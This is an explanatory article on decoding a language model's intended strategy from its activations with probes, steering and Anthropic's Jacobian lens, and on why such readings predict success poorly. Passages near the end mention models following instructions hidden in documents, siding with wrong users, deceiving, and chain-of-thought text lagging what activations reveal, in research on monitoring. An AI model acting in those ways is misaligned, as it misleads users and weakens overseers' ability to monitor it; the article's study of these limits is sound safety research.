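# Reading a Model's Intended Strategy and Predicting Whether It Will Succeed

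## Strategy, execution and outcome

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the network performs a series of calculations on the text so far, and anyone with access to its internals can record the intermediate numbers. These numbers contain a lot of information about text the model has not yet written. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded them in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters just before the first word of an answer. Using only these numbers, they could predict, well above chance, how long the answer would be, how many reasoning steps it would contain and which animal a story would feature.

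Results like this suggest that we could supervise AI systems by finding out what a system is set to do before it does it. This is attractive when the finished work is hard to check. But good evidence about the approach a model is about to take can be almost useless for predicting whether its work will succeed.

### Activations, probes and chains of thought

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. These intermediate numbers are called activations, or hidden states. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses activations from Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, at the last token of each of 444 programming tasks. Each layer produced 2,560 numbers per task. A person could read such a list and learn nothing from it, so researchers use probes.

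A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method. Researchers run the model on many examples, store the activations, label each example with the property, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. They then test the probe on held-out examples. The model does not change during this process.

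Dong and colleagues trained some probes to predict the number of reasoning steps in an answer and others to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be correct. Both kinds use activations from the end of the prompt, but the training labels for the step-count probes don't record whether the answer was correct. Their accuracy at predicting step counts is therefore not evidence that they can identify which answers will be wrong.

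A probe's good score needs careful interpretation, even for the label it was trained to predict. Belinkov describes a control in which researchers replace the labels with random ones. A probe that still scores well has memorized its training examples and found little in the model. Researchers also need to rule out simpler explanations. In the programming study, prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether the code would pass its tests, so the researchers also ran their probe on activations from which they had subtracted whatever prompt length explained linearly. A probe that passes such checks shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Belinkov stresses this limit, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeat the caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research.

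Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If a probe gives each run of a model a score, with higher scores meaning success is more likely, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a high AUROC even if its scores are badly wrong as probabilities of success.

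Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is easier to read than activations, but the two can disagree. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares activation probes with a monitor that reads the chain of thought, using two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the probes could predict the model's eventual answer much earlier in the reasoning than the monitor could. On harder science questions, the two methods improved at about the same pace.

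### Four questions about one piece of work

Psychologists who study human error have long distinguished between planning an action and carrying it out. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, James Reason sorts errors by whether the person had a prior intention, whether the actions went as planned, and whether they achieved the desired result. A physician who correctly decides on 0.5 milligrams of a drug but writes 5 on the prescription has made a slip. Using the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney disease is what Reason calls a mistake, even if the arithmetic is correct. The US Institute of Medicine renamed slips "errors of execution" and mistakes "errors of planning", according to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, a review of the medical definitions.

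Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw the same line for language models. Planning, in their usage, is deciding which steps to take and in what order; execution is carrying them out. For judging a model's work it helps to split things a little further, into four questions:

1. Which strategy does the model intend, that is, what approach is it set to take?
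2. Does that strategy suit the task, so that following it correctly would solve the problem?
3. Does the model execute the strategy correctly?
4. Is the outcome good, judged against the task?

"Intend" is used here as shorthand for the network state that leads a model towards one approach and away from others. The word does not imply that the model has wishes or awareness.

Suitability depends on the task as much as on the strategy. To multiply 47 by 68, a person might round both numbers and compute 50 × 70 = 3500, which is a good estimate but not the exact product. For other problems, rounding helps in finding the exact answer. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) gives the example of 49 × 51, which equals (50 − 1)(50 + 1), or 2500 − 1.

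A suitable strategy and correct execution usually lead to a good outcome, but not always, so the last question is still needed. Reason points out that chance can ruin a good plan or rescue a bad one. A model can also choose the right answer on a multiple-choice test through reasoning that makes no sense. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) describes an experiment with LLaDA, a model that fills in a whole passage by repeated refinement instead of writing from left to right. The researchers gave it written plans for school-level word problems, then sorted 169 of its failures by hand. In 100 of them, the plan was right but the arithmetic was wrong. In 27, the plan had misled the model. In another 31, the model had reached the right answer but put it in the wrong format, which is a bad outcome for anyone whose software has to parse the result.

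Different people care about different questions on the list. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines an aligned AI by its intent, as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it performs well. A hospital or bank that uses the system will mostly care about the outcome.

### One multiplication, done twice

Suppose a model works out the earlier example, 47 × 68, twice. In both runs it splits 68 into 60 and 8, then correctly calculates 47 × 60 = 2820 and 47 × 8 = 376. In one run it adds these to get the correct answer, 3196. In the other it adds 2 and 7 in the tens column to get 8 instead of 9, and writes 3186.

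Both runs use the same strategy, and it suits the task, since splitting a factor and adding the partial products always gives the exact answer if the steps are right. The runs differ only in execution, and therefore in outcome. A perfect strategy probe, one that never misidentifies the method, would return "split 68 into 60 and 8" for both. Changing its threshold or adding training data would not let it tell the runs apart, because it measures only strategy.

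The example is invented, but its parts are realistic. Models vary from run to run on the same question, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, observe that sampling another answer often fixes a failure. Off-by-one digits are also common. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested small base models on 16,991 multiplications and found that in small Qwen models, errors in the higher digits tended to be off-by-one carries.

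The size of the numbers is less realistic. Balter and colleagues measure the difficulty of a multiplication by its "arithmetic load", the total count of digits times the count of non-zero digits. For 47 × 68 that is 4 × 4 = 16. On the curve they fitted for Qwen3-VL-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy is about 98% at this load and falls to 50% at a load of about 51, which is roughly a four-digit number times a three-digit number with no zeros. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, made no errors up to a load of 100 and began to falter only around 360, with ten-digit factors. Splitting and adding is a sound method at all of these sizes, but models make mistakes in carrying it out more often as the numbers grow.

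### How much a strategy can predict

The relation between strategy and success can be written as a formula. For a given model and task,

P(correct) = Σ P(strategy) × P(correct given strategy),

where the sum runs over all the strategies the model might take. P(strategy) is the chance that the model takes a particular one, and P(correct given strategy) is its success rate when it does. A strategy probe supplies the first factor. If it is perfect it settles that factor completely, putting a probability of 1 on a single strategy and 0 on the rest. It supplies nothing about the second.

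Researchers have to measure the success rate another way, most obviously by running the model repeatedly and counting successes. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this approach. It defines a strategy's usefulness as the probability that a particular model solves a particular problem when the prompt suggests that strategy, with the prompt format and sampling settings held fixed. It estimates this probability from several runs as (successes + 1) / (runs + 2), which keeps a few lucky runs from producing an estimate of 100%. In tests of Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the strategies most common in correct solutions were not reliably the ones that helped when suggested. These estimates apply to strategies suggested in the prompt, and the success rate could be different for a strategy the model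 arrives at unprompted.

Knowing a model's strategy may do little to improve a forecast of whether it will succeed. Suppose a model chooses strategy A 90% of the time and succeeds with it 70% of the time. It chooses strategy B the other 10% of the time and succeeds with it 60% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.69. An observer who knows only these rates should forecast 69%. An observer who also has a perfect strategy probe should forecast 70% if the strategy is A and 60% if it is B. In 90% of runs, the probe therefore changes the forecast by only one percentage point.

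The AUROC is no more encouraging. In 1,000 runs the expected counts are these:

| Strategy | Succeeds | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 630 | 270 | 900 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Both | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

There are 690 × 310 = 213,900 ways to pair a success with a failure. In 630 × 40 = 25,200 of these pairs, the success used A and the failure used B, so ranking A above B orders them correctly. In another 60 × 270 = 16,200, the success used B and the failure used A, so the same ranking is wrong. In the remaining 172,500 pairs, about four in five of the total, both runs used the same strategy, so the probe ranks them equally. Counting each tie as half gives a score of (25,200 + 86,250) / 213,900, or about 0.52, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

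The AUROC is low mainly because the two strategies' success rates, 70% and 60%, are close together. A strategy reading predicts success only to the extent that success rates differ between strategies. Improving the probe cannot help, since it is already perfect. The model's uneven choice between A and B matters less. If it chose each half the time, with the same success rates, the AUROC would rise only to about 0.55.

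A real probe might do somewhat better than this because it produces a graded score instead of a label, and the score could track something else, such as how difficult the model finds the problem. Difficulty can also affect the prediction when researchers pool many tasks. If a model tends to use column multiplication on hard problems and splitting on easy ones, then knowing the method helps to predict success across the pool because it indicates how hard the problem is, even if switching methods would not change the outcome on any single problem.

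The gap between reading a strategy and predicting success closes under two conditions. One is that a strategy always works and its rival never does. If the model either splits 68 and makes no arithmetic errors, or rounds to 50 × 70 and stops there, then anyone who knows the method knows whether the model will get the exact answer, and a perfect strategy probe predicts success with an AUROC of 1. Something close to this holds whenever a task is easy to carry out and the only real way to fail is to choose the wrong approach.

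The other condition depends on how "strategy" is defined. Someone could describe a strategy in enough detail to include every step, even a mistaken one such as "add 2 and 7 and write 8". Each such strategy always succeeds or always fails, so identifying it predicts the outcome perfectly, but only because the description includes the execution. To decode the strategy in advance, a probe would have to detect the mistake in the activations before the model made it, and the activations may not contain that information yet.

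Between these extremes, the value of a strategy reading depends on how often models fail while following a good strategy, which seems to be often. One sign is that 100 of LLaDA's 169 failures were arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the facts for a long running sum. Small chances of error still accumulated, and by the fifteenth turn Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs. For newer and stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, *PlanningBench* (2026) attributes between 61% and 84% of substantive failures on planning tasks to wrong calculations or assignments. That category includes bad scheduling and allocation decisions as well as arithmetic slips, so the share of pure execution errors must be lower by some unknown amount.

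A model's activations may still help predict whether it will succeed. P(correct given strategy) averages over everything about a run except its strategy, and activations may well carry some of that other information too. A correctness probe is trained on activations to predict directly whether the answer will be right. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that simple probes of this kind can partly predict a model's success before it generates any output, though the signal becomes harder to extract as models reason for longer.

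## How a model's strategy is decoded from its activations

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) built a strategy probe to test whether a model's activations, before it has written any reasoning, can be used to tell that it is about to call a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator.

### Building a probe for tool calls

The researchers first need a property that anyone can check once the model has finished, such as whether it called a tool. "Uses a sensible approach" would work badly because two people might label the same run differently.

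They then record activations at the same point in every run, before the behaviour appears. Esakkiraja and colleagues used the last position before the reasoning begins. They let each model finish its response, ran the whole text through the model again, and kept the activations from the positions they wanted. The whole text includes the decision, but the decision can't affect activations at earlier positions, because in these models the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it.

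The probe's labels come from what the model went on to do. When2Call, one of the study's two benchmarks, also supplies the correct action for every request, but the labels don't depend on it. If the model called a tool when it should have asked for more information, the run is still labeled a tool call.

The probe itself is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation vector x by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

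P(tool call) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Training adjusts the weights w until the probabilities fit the labels. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of nine positions in the text at each of several layers.

The probes were trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating until every fifth had been tested. Before the models began reasoning, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90 for both Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. These scores may be slightly too high because they come from the best of the layers tried.

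Held-out examples from the same benchmark share its wording and quirks, so a probe can do well on them by learning these patterns. A harder test is to train the probe on one dataset and test it on another.

### Six attributes of an unwritten response

Dong and colleagues ran this harder test on a much wider range of properties. They chose six attributes of a response and two datasets for each:

| Group | Attribute | Datasets |
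|---|---|---|
| Structure | Length of the response | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
| Structure | Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K, MATH |
| Content | Animal introduced in a story | TinyStories, ROCStories |
| Content | Option chosen in a multiple-choice question | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
| Behaviour | Whether the chosen option is correct | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Behaviour | Whether the model's verdict on a claim matches the truth | CREAK, FEVER |

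Their probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, which can detect relationships that logistic regression would miss. They tested four chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, along with the base version of each, the model before its developers tuned it to follow instructions. For each attribute, they used 60% of the examples for training, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test.

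In the chat models, the predicted lengths and step counts followed the real ones closely. In the base models, the relationship was weaker but still positive. For the other four attributes, the probes beat random guessing in both kinds of model. When the researchers trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on its partner, accuracy dropped, but the predicted lengths and step counts stayed strongly correlated with the real ones, and the classifiers stayed above their baseline. The probes had therefore learned more than patterns specific to one dataset.

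Dong and colleagues also tested larger models, of up to 72 billion parameters, on length and story animals. Within each family, the probes did better on larger models, though size did not explain the differences between families. The probes also predicted answer length better than the models did when asked to estimate it in advance. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better.

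These results come from models that always produced the most probable next token, so each prompt had exactly one response to predict. Deployed models usually sample, so the same prompt can lead to a different length or a different animal. Dong and colleagues also did not establish whether the information they decoded influences the response.

For story animals and for correctness, probe accuracy started high, fell in the middle of the response and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues reused probes they had already trained, so a mismatch between training and test positions could explain part of the dip. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a new probe for each position and also saw a dip, about 5% of the way into the reasoning.

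### Why a predictable failure is not a planned one

Dong and colleagues describe all six attributes as things the model plans, which is misleading for correctness. They formally define an attribute as something that can be computed from the response, such as its number of tokens. As they acknowledge, computing correctness also requires an answer key, because the same response "B" can be right for one question and wrong for another. A model can plan to answer "B", but whether "B" is correct depends on a fact outside the model.

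A probe can still predict correctness from the prompt, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 anatomy questions correctly but 40 of 100 pharmacology questions. A probe that detects only the subject, and ranks anatomy above pharmacology, gets an AUROC of about 0.71 even if the model hasn't chosen any of its answers in advance, so the score doesn't show that the model planned them.

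Such predictions may be very useful, but they are evidence about how likely the model is to succeed, not about its strategy. The same is true of the attribute that records whether the model judged a claim correctly.

### Answers that precede the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested whether a model's answer can be decoded before the model writes out the reasoning that the answer would be expected to depend on. The researchers gave five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded activations at the final colon.

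Their probe is even simpler than a logistic regression. They averaged the activations from training runs in which the model eventually answered "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = (mean activation before "yes") − (mean activation before "no")

The probe is a direction in the space of activations, and it scores a new question by how closely the model's activations on that question point in that direction. The two answer options were put in random order, and runs were labelled by the meaning of the chosen answer instead of its letter, so the probe could not succeed by predicting "A".

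The AUROC was above 0.9 on most tasks. Averaging the published figures over the five models gives this picture:

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Sports | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

The answer is hardest to predict on logical deduction, where written reasoning helps most. This makes sense if the models work out those answers while they write. In GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained specifically to reason, Cox and colleagues found that early answers were considerably harder to decode on every task except anachronisms.

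The probe predicts which answer the model will give, not whether that answer is right. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B on anachronisms, the probe had an AUROC of 0.988, but the model got only 67% of those questions right with reasoning. An observer using the probe could have predicted almost all of the model's answers in advance, including many wrong ones.

An early answer can also change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted reasoning for the opposite answer, it changed far more often, including in more than half of cases for every model on the anachronisms task.

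A method for solving a problem is closer to what people usually mean by a strategy than a simple decision like calling a tool or saying "yes", but there is less evidence that such methods can be decoded. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) reports that information about solution strategies is decodable from a base model's hidden states. In its experiments, standard training objectives failed to isolate this information in a separate variable that would select the strategy, but a modified objective succeeded. The resulting variable could transfer a strategy from one problem to another.

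### Testing a direction by steering

To find out whether the information that a probe decodes affects behaviour, researchers can change the activations and see what happens. The usual method is to take the direction that separates the two behaviours and add a multiple of it while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

A positive α pushes the model towards one behaviour and a negative α towards the other. If the direction matters, the model's decision should change.

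In Cox and colleagues' experiments, pushing a model's activations along the probe's direction often changed its answer. The abstract of an earlier version of their work, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that this happened in over 50% of cases. That rate means little alone, because any large enough disturbance can damage a model's ability to reason, and a model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions changes its answer about half the time. The researchers therefore compared it with equally strong pushes in random directions at right angles to the probe's. The probe's direction was more effective in every case, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which were less affected by the random pushes.

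The reasoning often changed along with the answer. After steering, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer. In other cases the model gave correct premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered tool-calling decisions on 100 held-out examples for each direction. At the highest strength, with reasoning switched on, the share of decisions that changed was as follows:

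| Model | Benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, adding a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. The tool calls induced by steering could be odd. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play songs, but with steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

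GLM's results on When2Call show that a high AUROC does not guarantee control over a model's decisions. The probe predicted GLM's decisions very well, but steering rarely changed them. Cox and colleagues could also decode GPT-OSS-20B's answers about anachronisms with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering had a negligible effect. In these cases, the decoded direction may not drive the decision, or the intervention may have been the wrong kind.

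Successful steering can also have more than one explanation. Cox and colleagues added their direction at every token the model generated, including the answer, so some of the effect could come from making the word "yes" more likely at the end without changing an earlier decision. They point out that stopping the intervention just before the answer would help separate the two explanations.

### Detecting a behaviour and predicting it

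Many researchers train probes on text in which a behaviour has already happened. For example, they collect responses in which a model refuses a request and others in which it complies, then look for the difference in activations. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) found that such probes predict poorly what the model will do next.

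The study covered four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and six behaviours, including refusing requests, following instructions hidden in a document, and siding with a user who was in the wrong. The outcome was often not settled at the outset. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some of ten attempts but not in others.

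The outcome of one finished run is therefore a crude label for partial reasoning. Kortukov and colleagues cut each response off after every sentence, had the model complete it ten times from each point, and used the share of completions that showed the behaviour as the label. The outcome could depend on small details. In one example, the model had a 70% chance of complying with a request after an opening that began with "Okay" and a 40% chance after one that began with "Alright".

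They trained one set of linear probes on activations from all the sentences, with these probabilities as labels. These probes identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. They trained a second set only on activations from final answers, where the behaviour was already visible in the text. The second set did much worse than the first on unfinished reasoning, but the gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and disappeared in the final answers.

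Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent behaviour already in the text differently from behaviour still to come, and they call the two kinds of representation detection features and prediction features. Some of the gap might instead arise because mid-reasoning activations differ from those in an answer in many other ways, which would hurt any probe trained only on answers. In either case, a probe that recognises deceptive text, for instance, may fail to recognise a model that is about to deceive, and its accuracy on finished answers won't reveal the problem.

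They also used the prediction probes to guide the models. At each step the model wrote several candidate sentences, and the method kept the one the probe scored highest or lowest for the behaviour. In the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, short-sighted choices about rewards normally made up 46% of responses, and this procedure could lower the share to 5% or raise it to 89%.

### The Jacobian lens

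A probe can only find a property that someone thought to look for. In July 2026, Anthropic published a method called the Jacobian lens, which needs neither a chosen property nor labels (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). It converts an activation vector into a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

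The method starts from a small change to the activations at one layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones. For small changes, this effect is approximately a multiplication by a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. On a single prompt, that matrix reflects the details of the prompt as well as the model's general tendencies. Anthropic's researchers therefore averaged it over token positions and a thousand prompts, which gave them one matrix J for each layer. To read an activation vector h, they compute

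lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lens essentially replaces the remaining layers with their average effect.

The top words often name things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's researchers gave a Claude model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers before the model answered "8". When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. Such readings show some of the execution as well as the approach, because an observer can check the intermediate values.

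To test whether the decoded words affect the model's output, the researchers swapped one word's direction for another's and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a rhyming couplet, the lens showed "fight" as the planned last word before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

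Another test came closer to a choice of strategy. The prompt described a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and said whether the last result had made the model happy or sad. The prompt named both strategies, repeating the last choice and switching, but only the one that fit the result was prominent in the lens. Swapping the two reversed the model's choice in both directions.

Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, like the spider prompt, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word worked at clearly earlier layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the direction for "spider" doesn't simply contain some of the answer "8", since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

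These models are larger and more capable than those in most probing studies, and the causal evidence is good. But the lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. Some of its readings make no sense to people. Swaps between words for small numbers often failed, which is a particular problem for studying arithmetic. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens's.

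The lens also misses processing that the paper describes as automatic. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and used the lens to replace "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens might likewise miss a strategy that a model has practised heavily. The researchers say they are not comfortable claiming that the lens is sufficient for monitoring a model's alignment.

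Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reached a similar view in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation. Nanda found the main evidence compelling and expects the lens to be a "useful (but limited) tool" that could, for example, help auditors generate hypotheses about strange behaviour. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

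### Ruling out shortcuts

A model's activations at the end of a prompt depend only on its weights and the text of the prompt. A probe may therefore succeed only because the answer is easy to guess from the text, just as someone who reads the opening of a story can often guess which animals are likely to appear in it. This makes random guessing too easy a baseline. Before claiming that activations add something, researchers should compare the probe with a predictor that has only the text.

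Whether a probe appears to outperform text-based prediction also depends on the text predictor it is compared with. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicted answer correctness with an AUROC of about 0.76, compared with 0.52 for simple surface features of the text and 0.64 for a word-frequency classifier. The probe had no clear advantage over a fine-tuned language model given the same text.

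*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows that a reading can go wrong in many ways. It tested whether a model's activations contain the path the model decided against. Each prompt described a small artificial world in which actions A and B each led through a series of named states to a different reward. The model had to choose the better action, and a probe had to identify the state at the end of the other path.

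Before recording any activations, Sion checked 300 pilot worlds and found that this state always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. Anyone could identify it by looking for the smallest number, without following a path. A probe might have scored perfectly without showing that the model had considered the alternative. Sion used the second state along the unchosen path as the target instead.

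The revised test used Gemma-4-31B-it, after several other models had failed to choose well enough between A and B. The probe had to pick the correct one of six states in both worlds of a related pair. Independent guessing would do this about 2.8% of the time, and the probe did it in 2.0% of 293 pairs. Probes trained on shuffled targets did equally well. A predictor that used a few features of the text and the model's observed choice succeeded in 19.5%, so even an activation probe that reached 15%, about five times the guessing rate, would have done worse than this predictor.

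A failed probe also needs checking, because the probe itself may be at fault. Sion tried the same kind of probe on states that the prompt explicitly links to the chosen action, and it couldn't reliably find those either. A better probe design compared the activations just before the answer with those from where the model had read each state's name. On the development data, it identified the unchosen state in both worlds of a pair about 69% of the time.

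The probe could have succeeded by decoding the model's choice and getting the alternative by elimination, because only two states were possible at that point, one on each path. A predictor that identified the state on the chosen path and then named the other one did better than the probe, at 82%.

Finally, Sion built pairs of worlds with the same chosen path and list of candidates, changing only how the unchosen path continued. This time the probe passed its positive controls, including identifying a state on the chosen path from twelve candidates with 89% accuracy. In the version of the test that best excluded shortcuts, the probe identified the correct continuation of the unchosen path 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sion treats this result as a limit on what this probe could detect, not as proof that the model represents no alternatives.

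## How far ahead the decoded plan reaches and whether the model follows it

A person about to count the 2s in a long string of digits knows the method but not whether the total will be odd or even. A language model could likewise settle on a strategy before doing most of the work or finding the answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this counting task, called Parity, and eleven others to measure how much of a model's later work its activations already contain.

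### One digit short of the answer

Their probe, Tele-Lens, takes the activations h at a single token of the chain of thought and converts them into a probability for each possible final answer:

P = softmax(L · B · g(A · h))

The matrix A compresses the activations to 256 numbers, g is a simple nonlinear function, and B expands the result back to the activations' original size. L is the model's own vocabulary-scoring matrix, which the Jacobian lens also uses. Training changes A and B but not L. Xu and colleagues also used variants of this design to predict each of the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

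Parity is one of three tasks that need a long series of explicit steps. Another, Cycle, asks whether a path connects two points in a network of arrows. The tasks outside this group include mathematics, logic puzzles, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on these tasks. The smaller model's reasoning was about an eighth as long and much more regular, so they treat its results as an upper limit on how much planning to expect.

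On Parity, they measured the probability that the probe gave to the final answer just after the model had counted each of the last few digits:

| Digits left to count | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B model | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | not given | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

With one digit left, the model has already written the count so far, and the last digit is in the prompt. Finishing the count would be easy for a person, but the probe is still at chance. The count so far is little help by itself, because the last digit is about as likely to change the answer as not, judging by the two example strings the paper prints, where the digit being counted makes up 44% and 64% of the string.

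The method, by contrast, is very easy to predict. The trained model goes through the string digit by digit in a fixed format, and Tele-Lens could predict its tokens further ahead on Parity and Cycle than on other tasks. For most tasks, the probe's top five guesses included the true token more than half the time for only the next two tokens. An observer of the Parity runs could therefore be sure of the strategy and much of the upcoming text without learning anything about the answer.

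The adapter finds the answer easily once the counting is over, and Qwen3-32B can't produce it early either, which suggests that the answer isn't already present in a form the adapter misses. When the researchers made the model answer without reasoning, it got 46.8% of Parity questions right, slightly below chance, compared with 80.9% with reasoning. According to theoretical work they cite, this may be because a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many dependent operations it can perform before each token, so a long calculation has to pass through the written text.

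Reasoning length was also hard to predict from the first tokens. The apparent exceptions were Parity and the third step-by-step task, finding the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list. On both, the reasoning grows with the length of the input, which is available from the start. On Cycle, where predictions were poor, it grows with the length of the path, which the model has not yet traced. Dong and colleagues predicted the number of steps in school and competition mathematics much more successfully, but their models always chose the most probable token and did not produce the long, exploratory reasoning of a model like Qwen3-32B.

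### Why answers to easy questions appear early

*Reasoning Theater* seems to give the opposite picture. Its experiments used two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought:

- An attention probe combines the activations of all the tokens so far, using learned weights.
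- Forced answering cuts the reasoning short and makes the model choose an option.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text and may decline to predict if the model hasn't yet indicated an answer.

On the general-knowledge questions in MMLU-Redux, forced answering and the probe had the same early lead over the monitor. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

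The researchers measured the gap between how quickly the probe and the monitor gained accuracy as the reasoning went on. A gap near zero means that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions the text of its reasoning did not keep pace with its activations.

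In 215 of 522 general-knowledge responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to end. In one of these responses, to a question about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Stopping the reasoning when the probe reached 95% confidence would have saved 68% of the tokens on this benchmark and kept 97% of the accuracy.

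The two studies fit together if the important difference is whether a model can answer a question without intermediate steps. Xu and colleagues' results for Qwen3-32B show how much this varies:

| Task | Chance | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 46.8% | 80.9% |
| Cycle | 50% | 45.4% | 96.6% |
| MMLU | 25% | 78.8% | 91.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 77.6% | 82.3% |

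Tele-Lens also found an early signal of the answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, which mostly test recall and common sense. Difficulty in this sense depends on the model as well as the question. *Reasoning Theater* found that answers to the same general-knowledge questions could be decoded earlier in larger models.

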